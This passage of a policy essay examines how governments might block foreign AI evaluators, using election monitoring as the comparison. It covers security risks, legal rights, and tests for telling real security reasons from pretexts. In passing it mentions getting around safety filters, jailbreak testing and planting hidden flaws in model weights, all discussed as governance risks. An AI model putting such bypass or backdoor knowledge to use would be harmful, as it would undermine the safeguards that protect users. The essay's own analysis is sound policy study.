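A government could stop most of this by banning its developers from publishing weights, but it might not want to. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, describes open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. If the committee is right, China would have to give up part of that strategy to keep foreign evaluators out.

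Remote testing has limits, however. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Developers rarely publish their training data along with the weights, so a foreign evaluator may find a strange behaviour and be unable to explain it. Evaluators of open models are much harder to block than election monitors because they can work from abroad, but this gives little protection to evaluators who need to look inside a closed model.

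### What they learn

Election observers mostly see things that the public is entitled to know, such as how officials counted the votes. A government would struggle to explain how a correct count could help an enemy. AI evaluators may learn how to make a model assist with a cyberattack, so a government can much more easily justify excluding them on security grounds.

Charnock and colleagues describe several risks of giving evaluators deeper access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack. Someone who tests models for several companies might also accidentally pass know-how from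 one to another.

According to the paper, leaks are unlikely, and companies can reduce the risk with precautions such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also discusses how to protect such tests from hostile states and insiders. Tlaie worked on both papers, and both argue for deeper access, but each of these precautions is ordinary in other industries.

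The plausibility of the security argument depends on the kind of access foreign evaluators would get. It is a serious objection to giving them the weights of an unreleased model that is good at hacking, but a poor objection to letting them send questions to a chatbot that is already on sale.

### Who loses from a ban

Keeping election monitors out mainly hurts opposition parties and voters, who by then may have little influence over the government. But a ban on AI evaluators could hurt a company that the government wants to succeed. Foreign customers have good reason not to rely on a developer's own figures, as the gap between DeepSeek's benchmark results and those from American evaluators suggests. A favourable report from a respected outsider can help persuade them to buy. This should make evaluators harder to block in countries that want to export AI.

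But many customers buy without one. DeepSeek's downloads from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the September evaluation. The House committee found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models.

A developer that wants an outside verdict doesn't need one from every evaluator. It might welcome a ban on the harshest one as long as a more lenient one could still sign its reports. Governments have long chosen lenient election observers over harsh ones, and developers already choose their evaluators. Industry would therefore resist a ban on all foreign evaluators more than a ban on one.

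### How quickly their findings age

A report on how officials produced an election result stays relevant for years, as the result itself does, but findings about an AI model can be out of date within weeks. DeepSeek released an experimental successor to V3.1 the day before the American institute published its September 2025 evaluation. On 1 May 2026 the institute called DeepSeek's V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. By June it considered another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for hacking, and in July Kimi K3 did better.

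AI evaluators are easier to block than election monitors, because a government can achieve much the same by delaying them. If an evaluator gets its licence or visa two months late, the developer may already have released the model and started to replace it. Delays can hurt election monitors too, but they usually know the date of the vote long in advance and can apply early. Evaluators often learn of a release only when the developer tells them.

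On the other hand, a government has less to gain from suppressing a report that people will soon forget. A ban would make more sense as a way to prevent future reports, or to stop an evaluator from regularly comparing each new model with the last.

### Whether someone else can do the job

A ban on foreigners matters less if people inside the country can do the same work. Russia had very good election monitors of its own, but the authorities used the ban on a foreign network to destroy one of them, Golos. A government that wanted only to protect secrets could exclude foreign AI evaluators and rely on domestic ones. The United States could do this more easily than most countries, since METR and several other evaluators are American and the state institute has agreements with the leading developers.

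State institutes have the staff and security clearances for sensitive work, but their governments decide how much they may publish and who runs them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says that one director of the American institute, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

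In June, administration officials told the institute to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let the institute publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised the institute for publicly showing how Chinese models compared with American ones.

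The assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July despite the pause. It may have been published because Britain was a partner in it, or because officials saw less harm in revealing the weaknesses of a Chinese model. If the second explanation is right, Americans can read their government's findings about foreign AI but not about the American models that most of them use.

A state institute can replace a foreign evaluator as a source of information for its own government, but not fully for the public or for customers abroad, who may suspect it of favouring national companies. The US institute's evaluation of DeepSeek gave them some reason for suspicion, since the institute's orders under President Trump's AI Action Plan include looking for "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of adversaries. Independent domestic evaluators are better substitutes, provided the government doesn't interfere with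 them.

### What legal rights they have

Election observers can at least cite the Copenhagen commitment when a government refuses to invite them. AI evaluators have no equivalent. They can draw on a voluntary code, some recent legislation and trade agreements, but most of the rights in these belong to others.

The most detailed terms are in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The chapter applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers who sign it agree to test these models themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too. The evaluators must have relevant expertise, protect their data properly, agree to keep commercial secrets, and be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. In return, the developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse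 their test questions without permission.

A developer can skip external testing in two cases. The first is when the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The second is when the developer has tried and failed to find qualified outside evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough.

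The second exception would weaken the Code's protection against a ban. If a government prevented every suitable foreign evaluator from working with a developer, the developer could issue its public call, find nobody and still release the model in Europe. The Code has no nationality rule, but it requires background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights. A developer under pressure at home could use these checks to reject foreigners.

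Developers can also decline to sign the Code of Practice and show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign in 2025, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese company.

Evaluators who work for the European Commission are in a stronger position. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how the Commission can use its power to test general-purpose models. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, up to the level the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

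The regulation doesn't require the Commission's outside experts to be European, but the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, or have had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. This could count against a commercial evaluator whose experience comes from working for developers. The developer may object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but can't veto the appointment. The AI Act itself doesn't cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an evaluator can't use it to get access to those.

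California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. It doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators, and they may leave details out of their disclosures to protect trade secrets or national security.

Trade law might seem more promising, because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, addresses governments' frequent use of testing requirements to keep out foreign goods. Article 6 requires governments to accept test results from other member countries "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is as reliable as their own. It also encourages them to let foreign testing bodies take part in their procedures on the same terms as domestic ones.

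Neither rule would help an AI evaluator much. Both concern tests of whether a product meets a regulation or standard, but most AI evaluations measure what a model can do and have no pass mark. The agreement covers goods, and it is unclear whether a model that customers use over the internet counts as a good. If testing is a service, the evaluator's rights depend on what each country has promised under a separate agreement on services. In either case, only a government can bring a complaint to the WTO, so an evaluator in London would have to persuade British ministers to start a dispute on its behalf.

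The security exceptions are also broad. Governments may base technical regulations on national security. The WTO's main agreements on goods and services also let a member take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in a war or other international emergency. In 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian limits on goods in transit, a WTO panel rejected Russia's view that it alone could decide when the exception applied. The panel examined the circumstances, found an emergency and ruled for Russia. In principle, then, a government can't avoid review just by citing security. But the WTO's appeal body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

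Evaluators who test a public model without an invitation have the fewest rights, even in countries with no hostile government. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examines the policies of seven leading developers and finds that none fully protected outside research. The developers' terms of service often prohibited tests that would reveal a danger, such as jailbreaking a chatbot. Researchers who ran these tests anyway risked losing their accounts or being sued.

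People who look for flaws in ordinary software are better protected than AI evaluators, because many companies promise not to sue them and the US Justice Department has safeguards for such research. The brief proposes a similar "safe harbor" for anyone who tests AI in good faith. More than 350 researchers and campaigners had called for one in an open letter in March 2024. A safe harbor from developers would not bind a government that designated the evaluator. But without one, a government that dislikes an evaluator may not need to act, because the developer can ban the evaluator's account under its own rules.

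### Models used for elections or censorship

AI evaluators are much more like election monitors when the subject they evaluate is political. An election commission might use an AI model to check the signatures that candidates must collect to get on the ballot. An evaluator that found the model rejected the opposition's signatures more often than the ruling party's would be questioning the government's right to rule, as Golos did.

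The evaluator also loses most of its other advantages. The commission decides who may examine the system, so the invitation comes from the government. The system runs on official computers and may have no foreign customers who would object to a ban. If the commission built it on an open model, the evaluator could test that model from abroad, but not the commission's instructions or the records it feeds in. The government could also argue, with some justification, that publishing the details would help people forge signatures.

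An AI evaluator might do better to call itself an election monitor. ODIHR already examines voting technology on its missions, and a specialist who joined one could rely on the Copenhagen commitment. This helps only where the government still invites ODIHR.

Censorship is easier to study from a distance because an evaluator can ask a model about forbidden subjects and read its answers. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that some of DeepSeek's censorship remains when people run the model on their own computers. A British or American team could therefore document it without entering China.

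But the team would need to test in the right language. When the American institute examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST reported heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who used only English would have missed most of it. Good tests need people who know the language and the local euphemisms for banned topics, and many such people are citizens of the country concerned or have family there. A Russian-style participation offence would threaten them even if the evaluator never left London. A censorship system that scans private messages on a government's own servers would also be hard to study, because no outsider can send it questions and see the results.

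### A state-owned developer

If the government owns the developer, criticism of the product is also criticism of the state, and the evaluator's contract is in effect a government invitation. Officials could end the contract by telephoning the chief executive, so they would not need a law on undesirable organisations.

A state-owned AI company may want foreign evaluators more than a private one does, because buyers abroad will suspect that it serves its government. State-controlled Russian companies such as Rosneft used the big international accounting firms for years because foreign investors trusted them. A state-owned AI company that wants to sell abroad might hire foreign evaluators for the same reason, though probably to test a finished product and not its internal research.

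A state AI institute would be a poor replacement for an outside evaluator when the state also owns the company being tested. The European Commission has to consider shared ownership, among other things, when it appoints experts. So an outside evaluation is most valuable to customers when a government can most easily prevent it.

Many companies fall between private and state-owned. The House committee describes Chinese open-model developers as backed by state policy and capital, and American developers sell to the Pentagon. A government with a large stake or a large contract may influence access nearly as much as an owner would.

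## Telling a real security reason from a pretext

A government may have a good reason to keep a foreign evaluator away from an AI model, and it may also want to suppress what the evaluator has found. Outsiders can struggle to tell which motive the government is acting on, because officials would give the same explanation in either case and could often say truthfully that the details are secret.

### The case for keeping some foreign evaluators out

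The best argument for excluding foreign evaluators is that nobody can recover a stolen model. If an evaluator copies a model's weights, or leaves them where someone else can copy them, whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards and run the model beyond the developer's control. In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and a leak of a model that can break into computer networks would be much worse. A government that waited for proof of an evaluator's carelessness would get it only after the weights had leaked.

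An evaluator can also do damage without the weights. In their RUSI paper on secure access, Hurel and colleagues describe "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model. Their example is a former Google employee whom American prosecutors accused of stealing information about the company's AI supercomputers. An evaluator who interviews engineers and reads internal test reports could learn equally valuable information without breaking any rules.

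An evaluator's honest staff may come under pressure from their home governments. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Russia can now block the property of emigrants it has convicted and refuse them passports. A state with such power over an employee, or over the employee's parents at home, could demand a password. Laws that punish people for working with foreign organisations therefore give other countries a reason to worry about those people.

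Funders may have an interest in the result too. A rival developer could pay for a harsh report. An investor who learned early that a leading model had failed a safety test could bet against the company's shares. A foreign government might fund an evaluator mainly to see American or Chinese models before anyone else does.

Officials can't always prove such suspicions in public, because the proof might expose an informant. They can also point out that nobody has a right to see a company's secrets, and that few people object when a state keeps foreigners out of its weapons laboratories.

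These arguments are much weaker as grounds for banning an evaluator's publications, since a published report is no longer a secret.

### How the risk depends on access

Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and the security industry for the RUSI paper, published in May 2026. They considered only closed models and left out testing by government regulators. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps significantly, and "low" that it helps only a little or indirectly. The table gives some of their ratings.

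| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send questions and read answers | Medium | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not rated | Low | High |
| See the results of earlier tests | Not rated | Medium | High |

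The experts considered the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous overall, because an attacker could plant a hidden flaw that would affect everyone who later used the model. They thought asking the model questions was among the least dangerous, but someone who asks enough of them can train a copy on the answers, as OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing.

The paper's ratings are informed guesses, labelled as indicative, and companies disclose few incidents that could confirm them. Most of its real cases don't involve evaluators. The LLaMA leak comes closest, and in none of the cases did an evaluator pass secrets to a government. This is only mildly reassuring, since few evaluators have had deep access so far.

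Even so, Hurel and colleagues conclude that evaluators' access needs "not a blanket restriction" but protections suited to each risk. Their recommendation on RUSI's summary page is blunter: "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". They work for, or are associated with, a defence institute, so they are unlikely to be naive about espionage. Google funded the work and has its own models to protect, though it may also prefer rules that developers help to write.

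The recommendation doesn't settle what to do if a risk remains after every precaution. But the paper lists many precautions, which makes it harder to claim that exclusion is the only option. The list includes background checks on staff and an inspection of the evaluator's security before it gets access. Neither depends on nationality, although the paper also suggests tying access to security clearances, which would keep most foreigners out.

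### Six questions to ask about a ban

The arguments over Russia's law suggest six questions that help to separate a security reason from a pretext.

1. *Does the government allege a specific act?* "An employee copied these files on 3 March" is an accusation that an evaluator can answer, while "its activities threaten the state" is not. In 2020 the Strasbourg court ruled for two men whom Romania had declared undesirable and ordered to leave. They had learned only the general legal category of the accusations, and their file showed no specific acts, according to the Council of Europe's *Violation of the Convention in the procedure to remove two Pakistani nationals*.

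2. *Is there evidence?* McBride, who assessed the Russian law in 2015, wrote that whoever reviews a case must look into the facts, and can't make the accused disprove the allegations.

3. *Does the government treat domestic bodies with the same access alike?* A local evaluator can lose a laptop too. The Strasbourg court lets states treat foreigners differently in immigration matters, but in the British detention case that McBride cites it refused to accept an immigration measure as the answer to a security threat that came from citizens as well. A government could still justify a difference by showing that foreign staff face pressure that local staff don't.

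4. *Would a narrower measure work?* If the danger is theft of the weights, the government can close access to the weights and leave the evaluator free to test the public version.

5. *Did the ban follow a critical finding?* This is suggestive but weak evidence. Evaluators often have their deepest access just before they publish, so genuine leaks may come to light at about the same time as critical reports. China listed TechInsights soon after its findings about Huawei's chips, but also in the middle of a trade dispute.

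6. *Do the penalties reach readers and partners?* This may be the most revealing question. A hostile intelligence service can read a public report anywhere, so fining a student for sharing it protects no secret.

An official could prepare for these questions, for instance by drafting a precise accusation and waiting three months after the report to act. A government with a sound reason may also explain it badly or refuse to explain it. The questions are therefore more useful for showing that a ban goes further than its stated reason justifies than for proving what officials wanted.

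Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits pretexts by forbidding states to restrict rights for purposes other than those the Convention allows. The European Court of Human Rights did not rule on Article 18 in the case of the four undesirable organisations, but it did in *Anti-Corruption Foundation (FBK) and Others v. Russia* (2025), which concerned Russia's laws on foreign agents and extremism. The court found that the authorities' real purpose was to eliminate the democratic opposition around Alexei Navalny.

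Finnerty (2026), in *The importance of judicial diction in the face of autocratisation*, explains how the court reached that conclusion without a confession or a leaked memo. The court considered how widely the authorities had pursued Navalny's associates, the huge scale of the searches and asset seizures, and the growing restrictions on political opposition in Russia. In assessing whether the searches were lawful, it also found that prosecutors had copied and pasted their requests without citing concrete evidence. PILA's *Coordinated Measures Against Navalnyy-Linked Organisations Found Unlawful and Abusive* (2026) reports that by July 2024 more than 50 people had faced criminal proceedings over their alleged involvement, and others for donating or reposting material.

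A single ban on an AI evaluator would show no such pattern. If a government banned five critical evaluators and no friendly ones, a court could infer a motive from that pattern. But the first evaluator banned might have to wait years for the other four cases. A court can sometimes identify a pretext sooner from official documents, as the California judge did in the Anthropic case.

### Who should check the government's claim

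Outsiders can often use public information to answer the questions about timing, penalties and domestic rivals. Checking a specific accusation and the evidence for it may require secret files, so someone independent has to be allowed to read them.

In 2016 the Venice Commission proposed that a judge should decide whether the security threat was real before any ban took effect. Russian prosecutors would have to apply to a court, which would weigh the threat against the organisation's freedom of association. The Commission also proposed that the law list concrete criteria for a ban and define what it means to direct or take part in an organisation's activities, and that the organisation receive detailed reasons.

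If Russia insisted on letting prosecutors decide, the commission wanted them at least to notify the organisation and explain the decision in detail. It also wanted the law to guarantee an appeal on the substance as well as the procedure, and to say clearly that a judge could suspend the ban during the appeal.

For AI evaluators, the criteria might include copying weights, sharing login details or lying about who employs the staff. An appeal that suspends the ban is harder to accept, because an evaluator that really was stealing secrets would have several more weeks to do it. A judge could solve most of this problem by suspending only part of the ban, so that the evaluator stayed locked out of the model but could publish, receive its fees and talk to its partners until the court decided.

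The European Court of Human Rights' standard allows governments more secrecy. Its judgment in *Al-Nashif v. Bulgaria* concerned a stateless man who had lived in Bulgaria with his family since 1992 and taught religious classes. The authorities deported him in 1999 as a threat to national security. They gave no reasons, and Bulgarian law barred any appeal. The government accepted that his classes were lawful but said they endangered the country's religious peace.

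The court accepted that the government's assessment of a threat deserves considerable weight. But it held that an independent body must be able to examine the reasons and evidence, and reject a security claim that has no reasonable basis in fact or is "contrary to common sense and arbitrary". The body doesn't have to be a court, and it can keep the reasons from the public. A representative with a security clearance can argue for the person concerned.

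A panel for AI cases could include judges and engineers who are cleared to read a developer's server logs. If the logs showed that an evaluator had downloaded an unusually large file, the engineers could check whether the download was part of an agreed test, without the government having to publish anything about the model.

The weakness is that the representative may be unable to discuss the secret evidence with the evaluator, as is generally the case in Britain's similar system. The evaluator might have an innocent explanation for the download and never learn that it needed to give one. In *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights tightened the rules. An independent authority must find that secrecy is justified, and other safeguards must make up for what the accused can't see.

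Both cases also protected people who already lived in the country. The rule that Romania broke covers only lawfully resident foreigners. McBride applied the *Al-Nashif* reasoning to organisations, but an evaluator in London that tested a model over the internet would probably have to rely on freedom of expression or association. The United States and China, where most of the important models are, do not belong to the Convention, so the standard can only be used there to judge how fair a procedure is.

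### Three hypothetical bans

In the first of three invented cases, a foreign evaluator has access to the internals of an unreleased model, and part of the model's weights later appears for sale. Server logs link the leak to an employee's account, and the government bars the evaluator from all unreleased models.

In another country, an evaluator says charities fund it, but tax records show that a third of its money comes from a foreign fund owned by a rival developer. The government bans every developer in the country from working with it.

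In a third country, an evaluator tests the public version of a state-backed company's model and reports that it helps users plan cyberattacks. Nine days later, prosecutors designate the evaluator a threat to state security, a designation that carries penalties like those in Russia's law.

| Question | The leak | The hidden funder | The unwelcome report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific act? | Copying weights | Concealing a source of money | None, only a "threat" |
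| Evidence? | Server logs | Tax records | None disclosed |
| Domestic bodies treated alike? | Yes, any evaluator that leaks loses access | No, local evaluators may keep their funders secret | No, a local university published similar results unpunished |
| Narrower measure? | The ban is already narrow | Compulsory disclosure or a second test | Removing dangerous details |
| Followed a critical finding? | No | Yes, four months earlier | Yes, nine days earlier |
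| Penalties for others? | None | Developers that hire it | Readers and partners |

The leak is a good reason to exclude the evaluator, but the logs show only which account was used, not who used it. In August 2025 Google's security researchers reported that thieves had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to take data. Someone could have stolen the evaluator's login in the same way. The government could still bar the evaluator for poor security, but would need more evidence to accuse it of espionage. If the government also punished people for sharing the evaluator's old reports, the leak would not explain that part of the ban.

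An evaluator secretly funded by a developer's rival is the hardest case. It has misled people about a serious conflict of interest, and the developer would be right to stop trusting its results. But a biased report is a scientific problem, and another evaluator can expose the bias by repeating the tests. The secret funding becomes a security problem if the rival received unreleased results or influenced which secrets the evaluator asked to see.

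Finnerty notes that the European Court of Human Rights, in its judgment on Navalny's organisations, stressed that foreign funding alone does not mean foreign influence. The government should therefore have to show what the funder got in return for its money. The government's concern is real, but its measure is too broad, and it tolerates local evaluators that hide their funders, which suggests another motive. Requiring every evaluator to disclose its funders would deal with most of the danger.

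The security reason given for the ban after the unwelcome report is almost certainly a pretext. The evaluator used a model that anyone could use, so it learned no secrets, and the penalties target people who might read about its findings. The government would have a better case if the report had included working instructions for an attack and the evaluator had refused to withhold them until the company could fix the fault. Even then, the government could order the evaluator to take down only the pages containing the instructions.

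### Protecting evaluators in practice

A secure testing site addresses much of the worry about theft. The model stays on protected computers, the evaluator brings its tests, and only checked results leave the building. But a tester who finds a way past the safeguards will still know it after leaving, and whoever checks the results could remove embarrassing ones. A site in a neutral country would avoid the visa problem, but few developers would send unreleased weights abroad, and export controls might forbid it.

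Accreditation would let an independent body inspect an evaluator's security, staff checks and funding, and certify those that passed. If foreigners could apply on the same terms, a government that excluded an accredited evaluator would have to explain what the inspectors had missed. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is similar in that it vets security researchers before giving them less restricted models, but it covers only cybersecurity, and the company decides who gets in. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for evaluators' access. A demanding standard might shut out small nonprofits that couldn't afford the inspections, and a government that controlled the accrediting body could reject foreign applicants.

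Under mutual recognition, countries would accept each other's accreditation of evaluators, who would then not need a separate inspection in each country. Trade rules encourage this for goods. About thirty countries, not including China or Russia, recognise each other's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria agreement. Since 2014, however, the agreement has mostly covered only the more basic levels of testing, and governments can insist on their own laboratories for more demanding levels. AI evaluators would probably face the same limit. Foreign governments might trust their accreditation for black-box tests but not for access to model weights, where evaluators need recognition most.

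State AI institutes can test models jointly, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. The institutes are used to handling secrets, and the British one assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Joint testing is the easiest arrangement for governments to accept, but it works best between allies, and either side can withdraw or block publication. Britain's institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, despite years of cooperation. Joint testing also does little for independent evaluators, and a government could exclude them by saying that the institutes already do the work.

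A foreign evaluator could instead design the tests and let a local partner run them. The partner's staff would see the model, and the foreign team would receive only the scores. This would largely remove the risk from employees under pressure abroad, but the foreign team couldn't follow up a strange answer or be sure that the partner had run every test properly. Under a Russian-style law, the partner would also bear most of the legal risk, as Golos did.

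Together, these protections would give a government fewer honest reasons to exclude foreign evaluators. They would not stop a government determined to exclude them anyway, since one that can ignore a court ruling can also ignore an accreditation certificate. By 2016 Russian law let the country's Constitutional Court declare international rulings unenforceable, and the Venice Commission's advice to delete those provisions had no more effect than its advice on undesirable organisations. Finnerty sees little hope that Russia will carry out the Strasbourg judgments, though they remain valuable as a historical record.
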